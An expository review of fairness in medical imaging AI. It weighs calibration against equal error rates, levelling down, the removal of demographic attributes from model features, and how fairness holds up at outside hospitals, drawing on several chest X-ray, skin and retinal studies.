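A risk score is calibrated within a group if it matches the actual share of sick patients, so that 70% of those who score 0.7 have the disease. When prevalence differs, only a perfect score can be both calibrated within each group and conditionally independent of the group. To see why, let m₁ be the average score of sick patients and m₀ that of healthy patients. Conditional independence makes both averages the same for women and men, and calibration makes each sex's overall average equal to its prevalence:

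men: 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀ = 0.3

women: 0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀ = 0.1

Subtracting gives 0.2(m₁ − m₀) = 0.2, so m₁ − m₀ = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every sick patient must score 1 and every healthy patient 0.

This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts the dispute. Journalists at ProPublica found that the program labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Its developer replied that the scores were calibrated. Both claims could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates.

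For a hospital, the conflict is less severe than it sounds. Petersen and colleagues distinguish equal error rates, which may be desirable, from equal distributions of risk scores, which conditional independence also requires. Suppose the classifier in the example reports the probabilities in the table as its score: 0.50 for flagged women, 0.79 for flagged men, 0.012 for unflagged women and 0.045 for unflagged men. This score is calibrated for both sexes, and any threshold between 0.05 and 0.50 gives equal error rates, even though the score reveals the patient's sex. Other thresholds can make the error rates unequal. A threshold of 0.6, for example, would miss every sick woman.

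### Variation within a diagnosis

Even if disease were equally common in both groups, one label can cover very different cases. Suppose half of the women with an effusion have 200 ml of fluid and half have 400 ml, while half of the sick men have 400 ml and half have 800 ml. A feature that measures volume then reveals sex among sick patients, so conditional independence rules it out. The encoder could discard volume altogether, or it could rank patients within their own sex:

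| Patient | Fluid | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 200 ml | Low |
| Woman | 400 ml | High |
| Man | 400 ml | Low |
| Man | 800 ml | High |

The ranking satisfies conditional independence, but it gives a woman with 400 ml of fluid the same feature as a man with 800 ml and a different feature from a man with 400 ml. Rebalancing the training data by sex and diagnosis wouldn't help, because it changes the number of sick women and men but not how sick they are. Researchers could also balance severity, but most datasets don't record it.

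Disease can also be harder to see in one group, for example because more breast or fat tissue lies in front of it. Petersen and colleagues argue that a model should then be less confident about patients in that group, even when they have the same disease. Suppose 95% of effusions are visible in men and 80% in women. To equalise its detection rates without raising more false alarms, a classifier would have to miss 15 effusions it could have found for every 100 that occur in men.

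### Different treatment inside the encoder

The encoder must recognise patients' sex to rank them within it, even though its final features don't reveal it. Petersen and colleagues conclude that invariance may require unequal treatment, which moves into the part of the network that extracts the features. They also claim that when a disease presents differently in two groups, the features can be matched only by treating similar patients differently. That is too strong, because the encoder can also discard whatever differs, as with fluid volume. But training rewards accuracy as well as invariance, so it should favour ranking within each sex whenever the ranking helps to predict disease.

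The evidence they cite comes from photographs of faces. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (*Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, 2022) trained networks to recognise traits such as smiling, with a penalty on any difference in the rate of positive predictions between two groups defined by an attribute such as sex. For each of 72 pairs of trait and attribute, they trained 12 networks with penalties of different strengths, then used a linear probe to predict the attribute from the last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the probe more accurate, and 62 of these trends were statistically significant. When the trait was "attractive" and the attribute was sex, the probe's accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points to 98%. The networks had learned to recognise sex more clearly, which in effect let them apply different thresholds to men and women.

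Those penalties acted only on the output. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect the same result in the final features when a method hides the attribute there, and they leave open whether it occurs in earlier layers. Invariant encoders could plausibly hide unequal treatment too, but nobody in this exchange has tested this, which could be done directly by probing the earlier layers. Lohaus and colleagues also argue that such treatment is likely to be unlawful in many situations in the United States, but the explicit ban they cite, on different cutoff scores, applies to employment tests.

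### Levelling down

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group improves or because the better-off group gets worse. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to mean achieving equality by making patients worse off without helping anyone else. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. Its developer can flag more borderline Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. Once any more false alarms would be unacceptable, the only way left to close the gap is to miss more cancers in white patients, which does nothing for Black patients.

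This happens because a rule that two groups must have equal sensitivity doesn't specify how high that sensitivity should be. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Changing the predictions for borderline patients reduces accuracy the least, so that model often flags more of them in one group and fewer in the other. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this could violate the medical principle of doing no harm.

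Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) provide some of the clearest evidence from medical images in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert with three penalties (adversarial, maximum mean discrepancy and a comparison of average scores) that push the scores of patients with the same diagnosis towards the same distribution in every group. Strong penalties equalised error rates between racial groups, but they did so by considerably lowering the AUROC and worsening calibration. No penalty strength made any group better off, and any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. The penalties acted on the score, and requiring the features to be exactly independent of group would be at least as strict.

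The detailed results are for the label "No Finding", which is unreliable. A radiologist read 1,200 of the reports that the labelling program had marked "No Finding" and agreed with the label for only 64% of them. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the classifiers also performed worst. Part of the age gap may therefore come from wrong labels, and a penalty that equalises error rates measured against those labels could make the true error rates less equal. Zhang and colleagues add that some gaps need no correction, for example if other illnesses make older patients' images harder to read.

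Parikh and colleagues found much the same trade-off. Conditional invariance equalised error rates well, with a risk of lowering performance for the better-off group.

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairSDE, which does the opposite of invariance by training the encoder to separate the groups. It also gives each group its own disease head. For each group, it then keeps whichever model does better on validation patients, the new one or the standard one. The table gives the AUROC for the worse-off group.

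| Images and attribute | Standard | Adversarial | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, sex | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.835 |
| Skin lesions, age | 0.751 | 0.729 | 0.760 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.815 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Chest X-rays, race | 0.817 | 0.813 | 0.822 |
| Glaucoma, sex | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.812 |
| Glaucoma, race | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.786 |

On the chest X-rays, adversarial training led to levelling down between the sexes, lowering AUROC by about 0.02 for both while narrowing the gap from 0.015 to 0.013. On the skin lesions, it reduced performance for the worse-off age group and widened the gap. But in the glaucoma data, it improved performance for the worse-off sex and narrowed the gap.

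FairSDE improved results for the worse-off group in all six comparisons, which is decent evidence that a model can do better for that group without removing the attribute from its features. However, the gains were all below 0.01, and each figure averages only three runs. In the glaucoma data, separate heads on ordinary features raised the worse-off sex's AUROC to 0.842, compared with 0.812 for FairSDE. The separate heads may therefore matter more than how strongly the features encode the attribute.

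A broader comparison also suggests that levelling down is common but avoidable. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared many methods with a carefully tuned standard model on seven image collections, two of which show skin conditions. Penalising gaps in positive rates between groups made both groups worse off in five collections and never improved both. An adversarial method that hides the attribute improved both groups in three collections, but in another three it helped the better-off group and hurt the worse-off one. A method that makes the features of images with the same label more similar across groups improved both groups in four.

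RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and doesn't use the attribute, had the best record. By the benchmark's count, it improved both groups in all seven collections. But on one of the skin collections, the worse-off group's average AUROC stayed at 0.847 while the other group's rose, so the gap grew from 0.041 to 0.050.

### Where the objections are weaker

Most of the argument concerns strict independence, and few developers enforce that. Petersen and colleagues accept that a mild penalty may help if it only stops the features from revealing an attribute more than necessary. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated what partial independence costs. For a yes-or-no classifier,

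gap in share flagged + gap in error rates ≥ gap in prevalence × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The gap in error rates here is the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and in false-positive rate. The classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity is exactly at the limit. Its error rates are the same for men and women, and it flags 34% of men and 18% of women, a gap of 0.16. This equals the difference in prevalence multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate, 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1). To halve the gap in the share flagged while keeping the error rates equal, a developer would have to halve the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate, for example by ignoring the image for half of the patients and giving them all the same answer. The limit gives only the minimum loss, and in experiments with income and criminal justice data, most encoders trained to hide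 an attribute lost more predictive signal than it requires.

A hospital that wants equal error rates can also pursue them directly, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group. This doesn't change the model's features, but it requires knowing each patient's group and openly treats the groups differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum for every group, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%, without requiring the groups to be equal. This would probably cause more false alarms in the worse-off group, but in cancer screening that is easier to defend than missing more cancers in the other group.

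Some differences in prevalence arise only from how patients were selected for the dataset. If effusions are equally common in women and men but the dataset left out many of the sick women, a perfect classifier would flag both sexes equally often in the wider population, so requiring marginal independence would not reduce its accuracy there. Enforcing independence on the uncorrected dataset would still penalise that classifier, so the developer has to rebalance the data first. Jones and colleagues generalise Zhao and Gordon's result. They prove that marginal invariance loses useful information whenever differences in prevalence, presentation or annotation make the attribute informative in the test data, which makes it futile for test patients who resemble the training patients.

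Invariance to scanners raises fewer objections. Hospitals want an encoder to cancel out the difference in grain between two scanners, even if it has to treat their images differently to do so, and scanner differences don't reflect anatomy that might be relevant to the diagnosis. The same conflicts arise when two hospitals have different disease rates, but each hospital can adjust the scores to its own rate, which is much less contentious than adjusting them by race. A model should still be less confident about images from a blurry scanner.

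Petersen and colleagues think invariant features are mainly useful for adapting a model to a new source of images that has no diagnoses yet, such as in scanner harmonisation. Without diagnoses, the developer can't check error rates at the new source or train on its cases, so matching features between the old and new sources may be one of the few options. This still goes wrong if the new patients have a different mix of disease.

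### Patients who fit no standard category

Petersen and colleagues also suggest that encoding an attribute can benefit some patients. A model that takes sex or race as an input has to put every patient into one of a fixed set of categories. A model that works from the image alone could learn only the relevant traits, such as how much breast tissue lies over the lungs, and represent them on a continuous scale. It might then work better for nonbinary or mixed-race patients. Methods with a separate head or threshold for each group require someone to decide which one applies to a mixed-race patient.

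They call this a highly idealised view, and there is little evidence for it. They cite Glocker and colleagues' finding that a disease model's features reveal race less well than the features of a network trained to predict race. But the features of a network trained on everyday photographs revealed race about as well as the disease model's, so the result doesn't show that disease training kept only the relevant traits. A better test would compare how accurately ordinary and invariant models diagnose nonbinary and mixed-race patients, using a dataset that records enough of them.

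## Does removing the attribute help on new patients and at new hospitals?

Removing an attribute from a model's features can't raise the best achievable accuracy for patients who resemble the training patients, but it could help when the data change. Two large studies seem to disagree about whether it helps, partly because they measured different things. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy within each group and found that removal usually left it unchanged or lowered it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* measured the gap between groups and found that chest X-ray models whose features revealed the least about patients' attributes tended to have the most equal error rates at outside hospitals.

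### Why removal can't be both effective and harmless

Let X_D be the parts of an image that the disease causes and X_A the parts that the attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_D might be the lesion and X_A the colour of the skin around it. Jones and colleagues call a dataset unbiased if X_A doesn't help to predict the diagnosis Y once X_D is known. A dataset can be biased if groups differ in prevalence, presentation or annotation.

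Write F_S for the features that standard training produces and F_R for the features after removal. Using mutual information, Jones and colleagues define two goals:

effective: I(A; F_S) > I(A; F_R) = 0 in the training data

harmless: I(Y; F_R) = I(Y; X) in the test data

Removal is effective if the standard features reveal the attribute and the new ones don't. It is harmless if the new features contain as much information about the diagnosis as the whole image does. The proof that no method can achieve both on similar data has three steps:

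1. Assume that standard training keeps only the parts of the image that help to predict the label. With unbiased training data it keeps X_D and drops X_A, so its features don't reveal the attribute and there is nothing to remove. Effective removal therefore requires biased training data.
2. Features that are independent of the attribute can't contain X_A. If the test data are biased, X_A would have improved the predictions, so dropping it loses information. Harmless removal therefore requires unbiased test data.
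3. If the training and test patients come from the same distribution, the data can't be biased in one set and unbiased in the other.

The first step fails when the image shows the disease perfectly. In the earlier example, 10% of women and 30% of men have an effusion, so a feature equal to the diagnosis partly predicts sex. The dataset still counts as unbiased, because once the fluid is visible, knowing the patient's sex adds no information about the diagnosis.

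The conclusion still holds, by a shorter argument. If features independent of sex kept everything the image shows about the diagnosis, we could calculate each patient's risk, p(Y = 1 | X), from those features, so the risk would also be independent of sex. If standard training keeps only the risk, its features are then already independent of sex and there is nothing to remove. The same argument works for conditional independence, which is independence from sex within each diagnosis.

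The assumption about standard training is weak because real networks keep far more information than they need. Even an encoder with random parameters reveals race to some extent. A developer can remove some traces of an attribute with almost no effect on diagnosis because the disease head wasn't using them. Even without the assumption, no set of features can contain more information about the diagnosis than the image itself. With unlimited data, then, removal can't beat standard training on average for patients like those in the training set. With little data, removal might help by making the network less likely to learn coincidences. Jones and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that it matters for large networks trained on large datasets.

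### Experiments with planted bias

The theorem doesn't settle what happens when the test data differ from the training data. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, which gave 11 pairs of dataset and attribute. For each pair, they chose one group to disadvantage (women, non-White patients, older patients or people with darker skin) and altered only that group's training images.

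| Planted bias | What happened to half of the group's sick patients | Effect of removing the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Their images became less sharp | Helped the group if the attribute was easy to read |
| Prevalence | They left the dataset | Little or no benefit |
| Annotation | Their labels changed to healthy | Little or no benefit |

Each pair had four versions of its training set, including the unaltered one. They trained networks on each version with standard, marginal adversarial and conditional adversarial training, using five random starts each, for 660 runs in total. They tested every network on unaltered images.

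Without planted bias, marginal removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all 11 pairs, as the theorem predicts. Conditional removal showed the same overall pattern, with and without planted bias.

The penalty on group information probably helped with blurred images because it discouraged the network from using the blur. Blur appeared only in sick patients from one group, so it was a cue to both disease and group membership, but it was useless in the test set. Real differences in presentation, such as more advanced disease in one group, don't disappear at the next hospital in the way this cue did.

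The failure with mislabelled patients is more surprising, because marginal independence should in theory suit that case. One possible reason is that training didn't remove the attribute. Jones and colleagues chose settings in which the attribute head did no better than always guessing the larger group, but Parikh and colleagues found that newly trained probes could still identify sex after adversarial training. The 660 runs are therefore good evidence about adversarial training as it is commonly used, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing the attribute completely.

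### Subgroup separability

Jones and Glocker use the term subgroup separability for how easily a network can tell from an image which group a patient belongs to. It matters because a model's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions appropriate to each group:

p(Y | X) = Σₐ p(Y | X, A = a) p(A = a | X)

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of sick women and sick men, and half of these women are wrongly labelled healthy. For a patient with unmistakable signs of disease, a network that can recognise sex from the image learns a risk of 1 for men and 0.5 for women. A network that cannot recognise sex learns 0.75 for both. With a threshold of 0.6, the first network misses all of these women and the second misses none.

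Jones and Glocker tested this by mislabelling a quarter of the sick patients in one group. Accuracy didn't fall significantly in any pair where the AUROC for the attribute was below 0.9. Above that, the mislabelled group did worse as separability increased. These are the AUROCs of networks trained to recognise the attribute:

| Images | Collection | AUROC for the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | PAPILA | Sex 0.64, age 0.81 |
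| Skin | HAM10000 | Sex 0.72, age 0.80 |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick17k | Skin type 0.89 |
| Chest | CheXpert | Age 0.92, race 0.94, sex 0.98 |
| Chest | MIMIC-CXR | Age 0.93, race 0.95, sex 0.99 |

Jones and colleagues found a similar trend when they removed the attribute. On average over the three planted biases, removal helped the disadvantaged group without hurting the other when separability was high, but considerably hurt both groups when it was low. They suggest that when an attribute is hard to read, its traces are more entangled with the signs of disease, so removing the traces also damages those signs.

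That may be right, but all six pairs above 0.9 in the table are chest X-rays, and all five below it are skin or retinal images. The trend could therefore reflect image type or collection size (PAPILA is very small) instead of separability. A better test would vary how visible an attribute is within one collection, for instance by adding a faint or obvious mark to one group's images.

### The study of 3,456 chest X-ray models

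The researchers behind *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* didn't plant any bias. They trained models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other public collections: CheXpert, two from Bethesda in Maryland, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. The 3,456 models came from combining

- four labels ("No Finding", effusion, enlarged heart and collapsed lung);
- four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex with race);
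- six training methods, including standard training, rebalancing and both kinds of adversarial training;
- 12 settings and three random starts.

For each model, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could predict the attribute. They also compared how often the model missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. For age, these rates differed by up to 30 percentage points.

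Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "No Finding" and age, 0.81 for enlarged heart and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for collapsed lung and sex. These correlations don't prove that the encoding caused the gaps. The comparison included models with a disease AUROC as low as 0.7, and a poorly trained network might encode less about age and also give patients more similar scores. Some training methods were also designed to reduce encoding or unfairness, and could have changed both.

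Debiasing worked well at the training hospital. Standard models for enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest patients. Two methods could close this gap with a similar AUROC: adversarial training, and giving extra weight to the group with the worst results. This is more encouraging than the earlier benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which strong penalties equalised error rates by lowering the AUROC. But the newer study highlights the best trade-offs among a great many models, so its results look better than a typical model's would.

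The fairer models were also less evenly calibrated. For "No Finding", the correlation between the gap in missed disease and the gap in calibration was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Their average precision and F1 scores tended to be worse too.

The most accurate models in Boston were usually also the most accurate on the outside collections. Fairness carried over much less reliably. For effusions and age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be the least fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

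A gap between groups can appear at a new hospital because the move changes one group's error rate more than the other's. A "No Finding" model trained on CheXpert missed disease about equally often in women and men in that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points that the developer could not have predicted from the CheXpert error rates.

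### Choosing the model that encodes least

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing any patients from the hospital that will use it. The researchers compared eight ways to choose a model using only MIMIC-CXR data. They considered only models whose AUROC was within 5% of the best standard model's. For each method, they measured how far the chosen model's gap in an outside collection exceeded the smallest gap of any candidate there, then averaged this over 42 combinations of outside collection, label and attribute.

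Choosing the model whose features revealed the least about the attribute gave smaller average gaps outside Boston than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The P-value was 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ when encoding was measured by the probe's accuracy and 2 × 10⁻¹² when it was measured by the probe's AUROC. In a separate comparison of training methods, marginal adversarial training had the smallest average gap outside Boston, with a P-value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ against standard training.

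These P-values greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence. A rank test on two sets of 42 results can't give a P-value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, so the study must have treated the averages from its 1,000 random resamples as separate observations in its rank test. More resamples would make the P-value smaller without adding any data.

If the test did compare 1,000 resampled averages for each option, its results imply that choosing by the probe's accuracy beat choosing by the Boston gap in about 76% of comparisons between resamples, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure is about 59% for choosing by the probe's AUROC, and about 80% for adversarial training against standard training. These advantages are modest and could plausibly depend on which 42 combinations the study included. A test that compared the options within each combination might give a clearer answer.

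CheXpert is the only outside collection that records race, so the evidence on race is limited to at most eight of the 42 combinations. The researchers also set decision thresholds separately for each dataset, so a hospital that wanted the same results would probably need its own labelled images.

### How far the two studies disagree

The studies disagree least about chest X-rays. Jones and colleagues found that removing the attribute did harm mainly on images where the attribute is hard to read, and could help where it is easy to read. Age, sex and race are all easy to read from chest X-rays, so the outside-hospital study tested removal only under the more favourable conditions.

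The two studies also measure success differently. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* uses the gap between groups, while Jones and colleagues used performance within each group. Suppose a standard model misses 10% of sick men and 20% of sick women at a new hospital, while a debiased model misses 19% and 21%. The debiased model is better by the first measure, because the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, but worse by the second, because it misses more patients in both groups. The requirement for a good AUROC limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

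The futility theorem applies only when training and test data have the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the outside hospitals. It does cover new patients in Boston, where debiased models had smaller gaps. Those smaller gaps are consistent with the theorem, because it limits how much information the features contain and places no limit on equality between groups.

Selecting a model that happens to encode little of the attribute also constrains training less than forcing every model to encode none of it. Jones and colleagues used one penalty strength for each method across all 11 pairs, while the other study could choose from 12 settings and discard inaccurate models. This difference can't fully explain the studies' different results, because adversarially trained models did best at the outside sites. But Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies saw benefits because removal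 was incomplete. On this view, a mild penalty discourages the network from relying on the attribute without destroying the signs of disease. They recommend reducing encoding to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair prediction, rather than to zero. Their explanation fits both studies, but nobody has tested it directly by varying how much information remains and measuring each group's errors at a new hospital.

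### Removing age from frozen features

A more direct way to test whether an encoded attribute causes the gap is to erase it from a trained encoder's features and see whether the gap changes. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased linearly encoded information about age, race and sex from two foundation models' features for CheXpert images. They then trained small networks on the features to detect disease and measured how often the networks labelled sick patients "No Finding".

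| Gap in missed disease, compared with the largest group | BiomedCLIP, before and after | RAD-DINO, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| Patients aged 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

The AUROC for disease fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. The change for patients under 40 was consistent across three random splits of the patients, but the change for Black patients could be due to chance. For patients over 80, BiomedCLIP's gap went from −0.027 to 0.035, so they went from slightly better off to slightly worse off.

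This is decent evidence that age information contributed to the gap. It also helps explain why Kim and colleagues saw almost no change after subtracting race from similar features, because they measured gaps in AUROC rather than in error rates.

The erasure was far from complete, since a small neural network could still identify sex from RAD-DINO's features with an AUROC of 0.994. Askari and Golnari also used the test patients' attributes to work out what to erase, which a hospital couldn't do for future patients. They did not repeat the erasure on their second collection, from the NIH, where the gaps were small and followed a different pattern. The result therefore applies to new patients from the same source, but it is unclear whether it would hold at another hospital.

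Parikh and colleagues also tested new patients from CheXpert. In their experiment on oedema with normalising flows, removing information about sex made the model's yes-or-no answers fairer but its risk percentages less fair. The gap in error rates between the sexes fell from 10 points after standard training to 5 with marginal removal and 2 with conditional removal. But the gap in how far predicted risk was from actual risk grew from 0.01 to 0.10 with marginal removal and 0.07 with conditional removal.

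They used tabular data instead of images to test what happens when disease rates change. They trained models on groups with equal rates of the outcome, then tested them on groups with increasingly different rates. With marginal removal, the gap in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With conditional removal, the gap in error rates stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. This supports conditional independence for hospitals that differ only in how common a disease is in each group, but real hospitals also differ in their scanners, referrals and labels.

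### Distorting the training images

Image augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, and it doesn't require records of the patients' attributes. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye effect. They hoped these distortions would hide cues to race, age and sex while leaving signs of disease visible.

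The distortions worked as intended for race. The AUROC of a network trained to recognise Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, while the average AUROC for disease findings fell only from 0.744 to 0.724. Sex remained almost as easy to recognise, with the AUROC falling from 0.992 to 0.986.

On MIMIC-CXR, training a disease model on distorted images reduced the average disparity in error rates by 5% for race (from 0.055 to 0.052), 14% for age (from 0.208 to 0.179) and 22% for sex (from 0.027 to 0.021). The uncertainty intervals were much wider than these changes, and the disparity in AUROC rose slightly for age and sex.

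The largest percentage reduction was for sex, the attribute that the distortions barely hid, and the smallest was for race, which they hid much better. If the method worked mainly by removing attributes, we would expect the reverse. It may instead make models fairer by improving disease detection in general. That would fit the benchmark by Tan, Hu and Zhang, in which random distortions had the best record of any method.

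Wang and colleagues report larger reductions, of 53% for age and 31% for sex, for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI. These figures are very uncertain because the whole dataset had only 272 people. The researchers used CheXpert as a second collection and again found that features from the augmented model revealed less about patients.

### Validation at outside hospitals

Large models that nobody has debiased show the same kinds of gap across several datasets. On MIMIC-CXR, the foundation model CheXzero missed disease more often in young, female and Black patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports consistent disparities on CheXpert, the NIH data and the Vietnamese collection. In the Spanish data, it examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. The rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage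 points between the sexes for 31 findings, and by more than 20 between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. Some of the most extreme gaps must be noise, such as a 100-point age gap for a breathing tube that appeared in only 163 images, but large age gaps in 45 of 48 findings are hard to explain by chance alone.

Debiased models have been tested less often on outside data, and most of the recent tests don't involve removing an attribute. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) used chest X-rays from two hospitals (CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR) and replaced the last layer of a network with a classifier built from decision trees. Combining this with active learning, in which an algorithm selects the most useful images for further training, reduced bias the most across sex, age and race, both on data like the training data and on data from the other hospital. This suggests that developers can sometimes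 keep a fairness gain at a second hospital by changing only the last layer, without removing the attributes the network encodes.

Other results are less clear. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested models that outline the heart on MRI scans. The uncorrected model had no significant bias on the outside data, so the corrections had no gap to close. Cropping the scans first did improve performance for both groups. *FairGen* (2026), which generates synthetic medical images for training, remained competitive in accuracy on three outside collections but improved only some fairness measures.

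The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* distinguishes between testing a method on stored images from another hospital and following its performance in actual use. Evidence from actual use is very scarce. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views of a fetus. Only 27 tested a model at a centre that had not supplied training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared results between groups of mothers, and none tracked how a bias correction performed as new patients came in.
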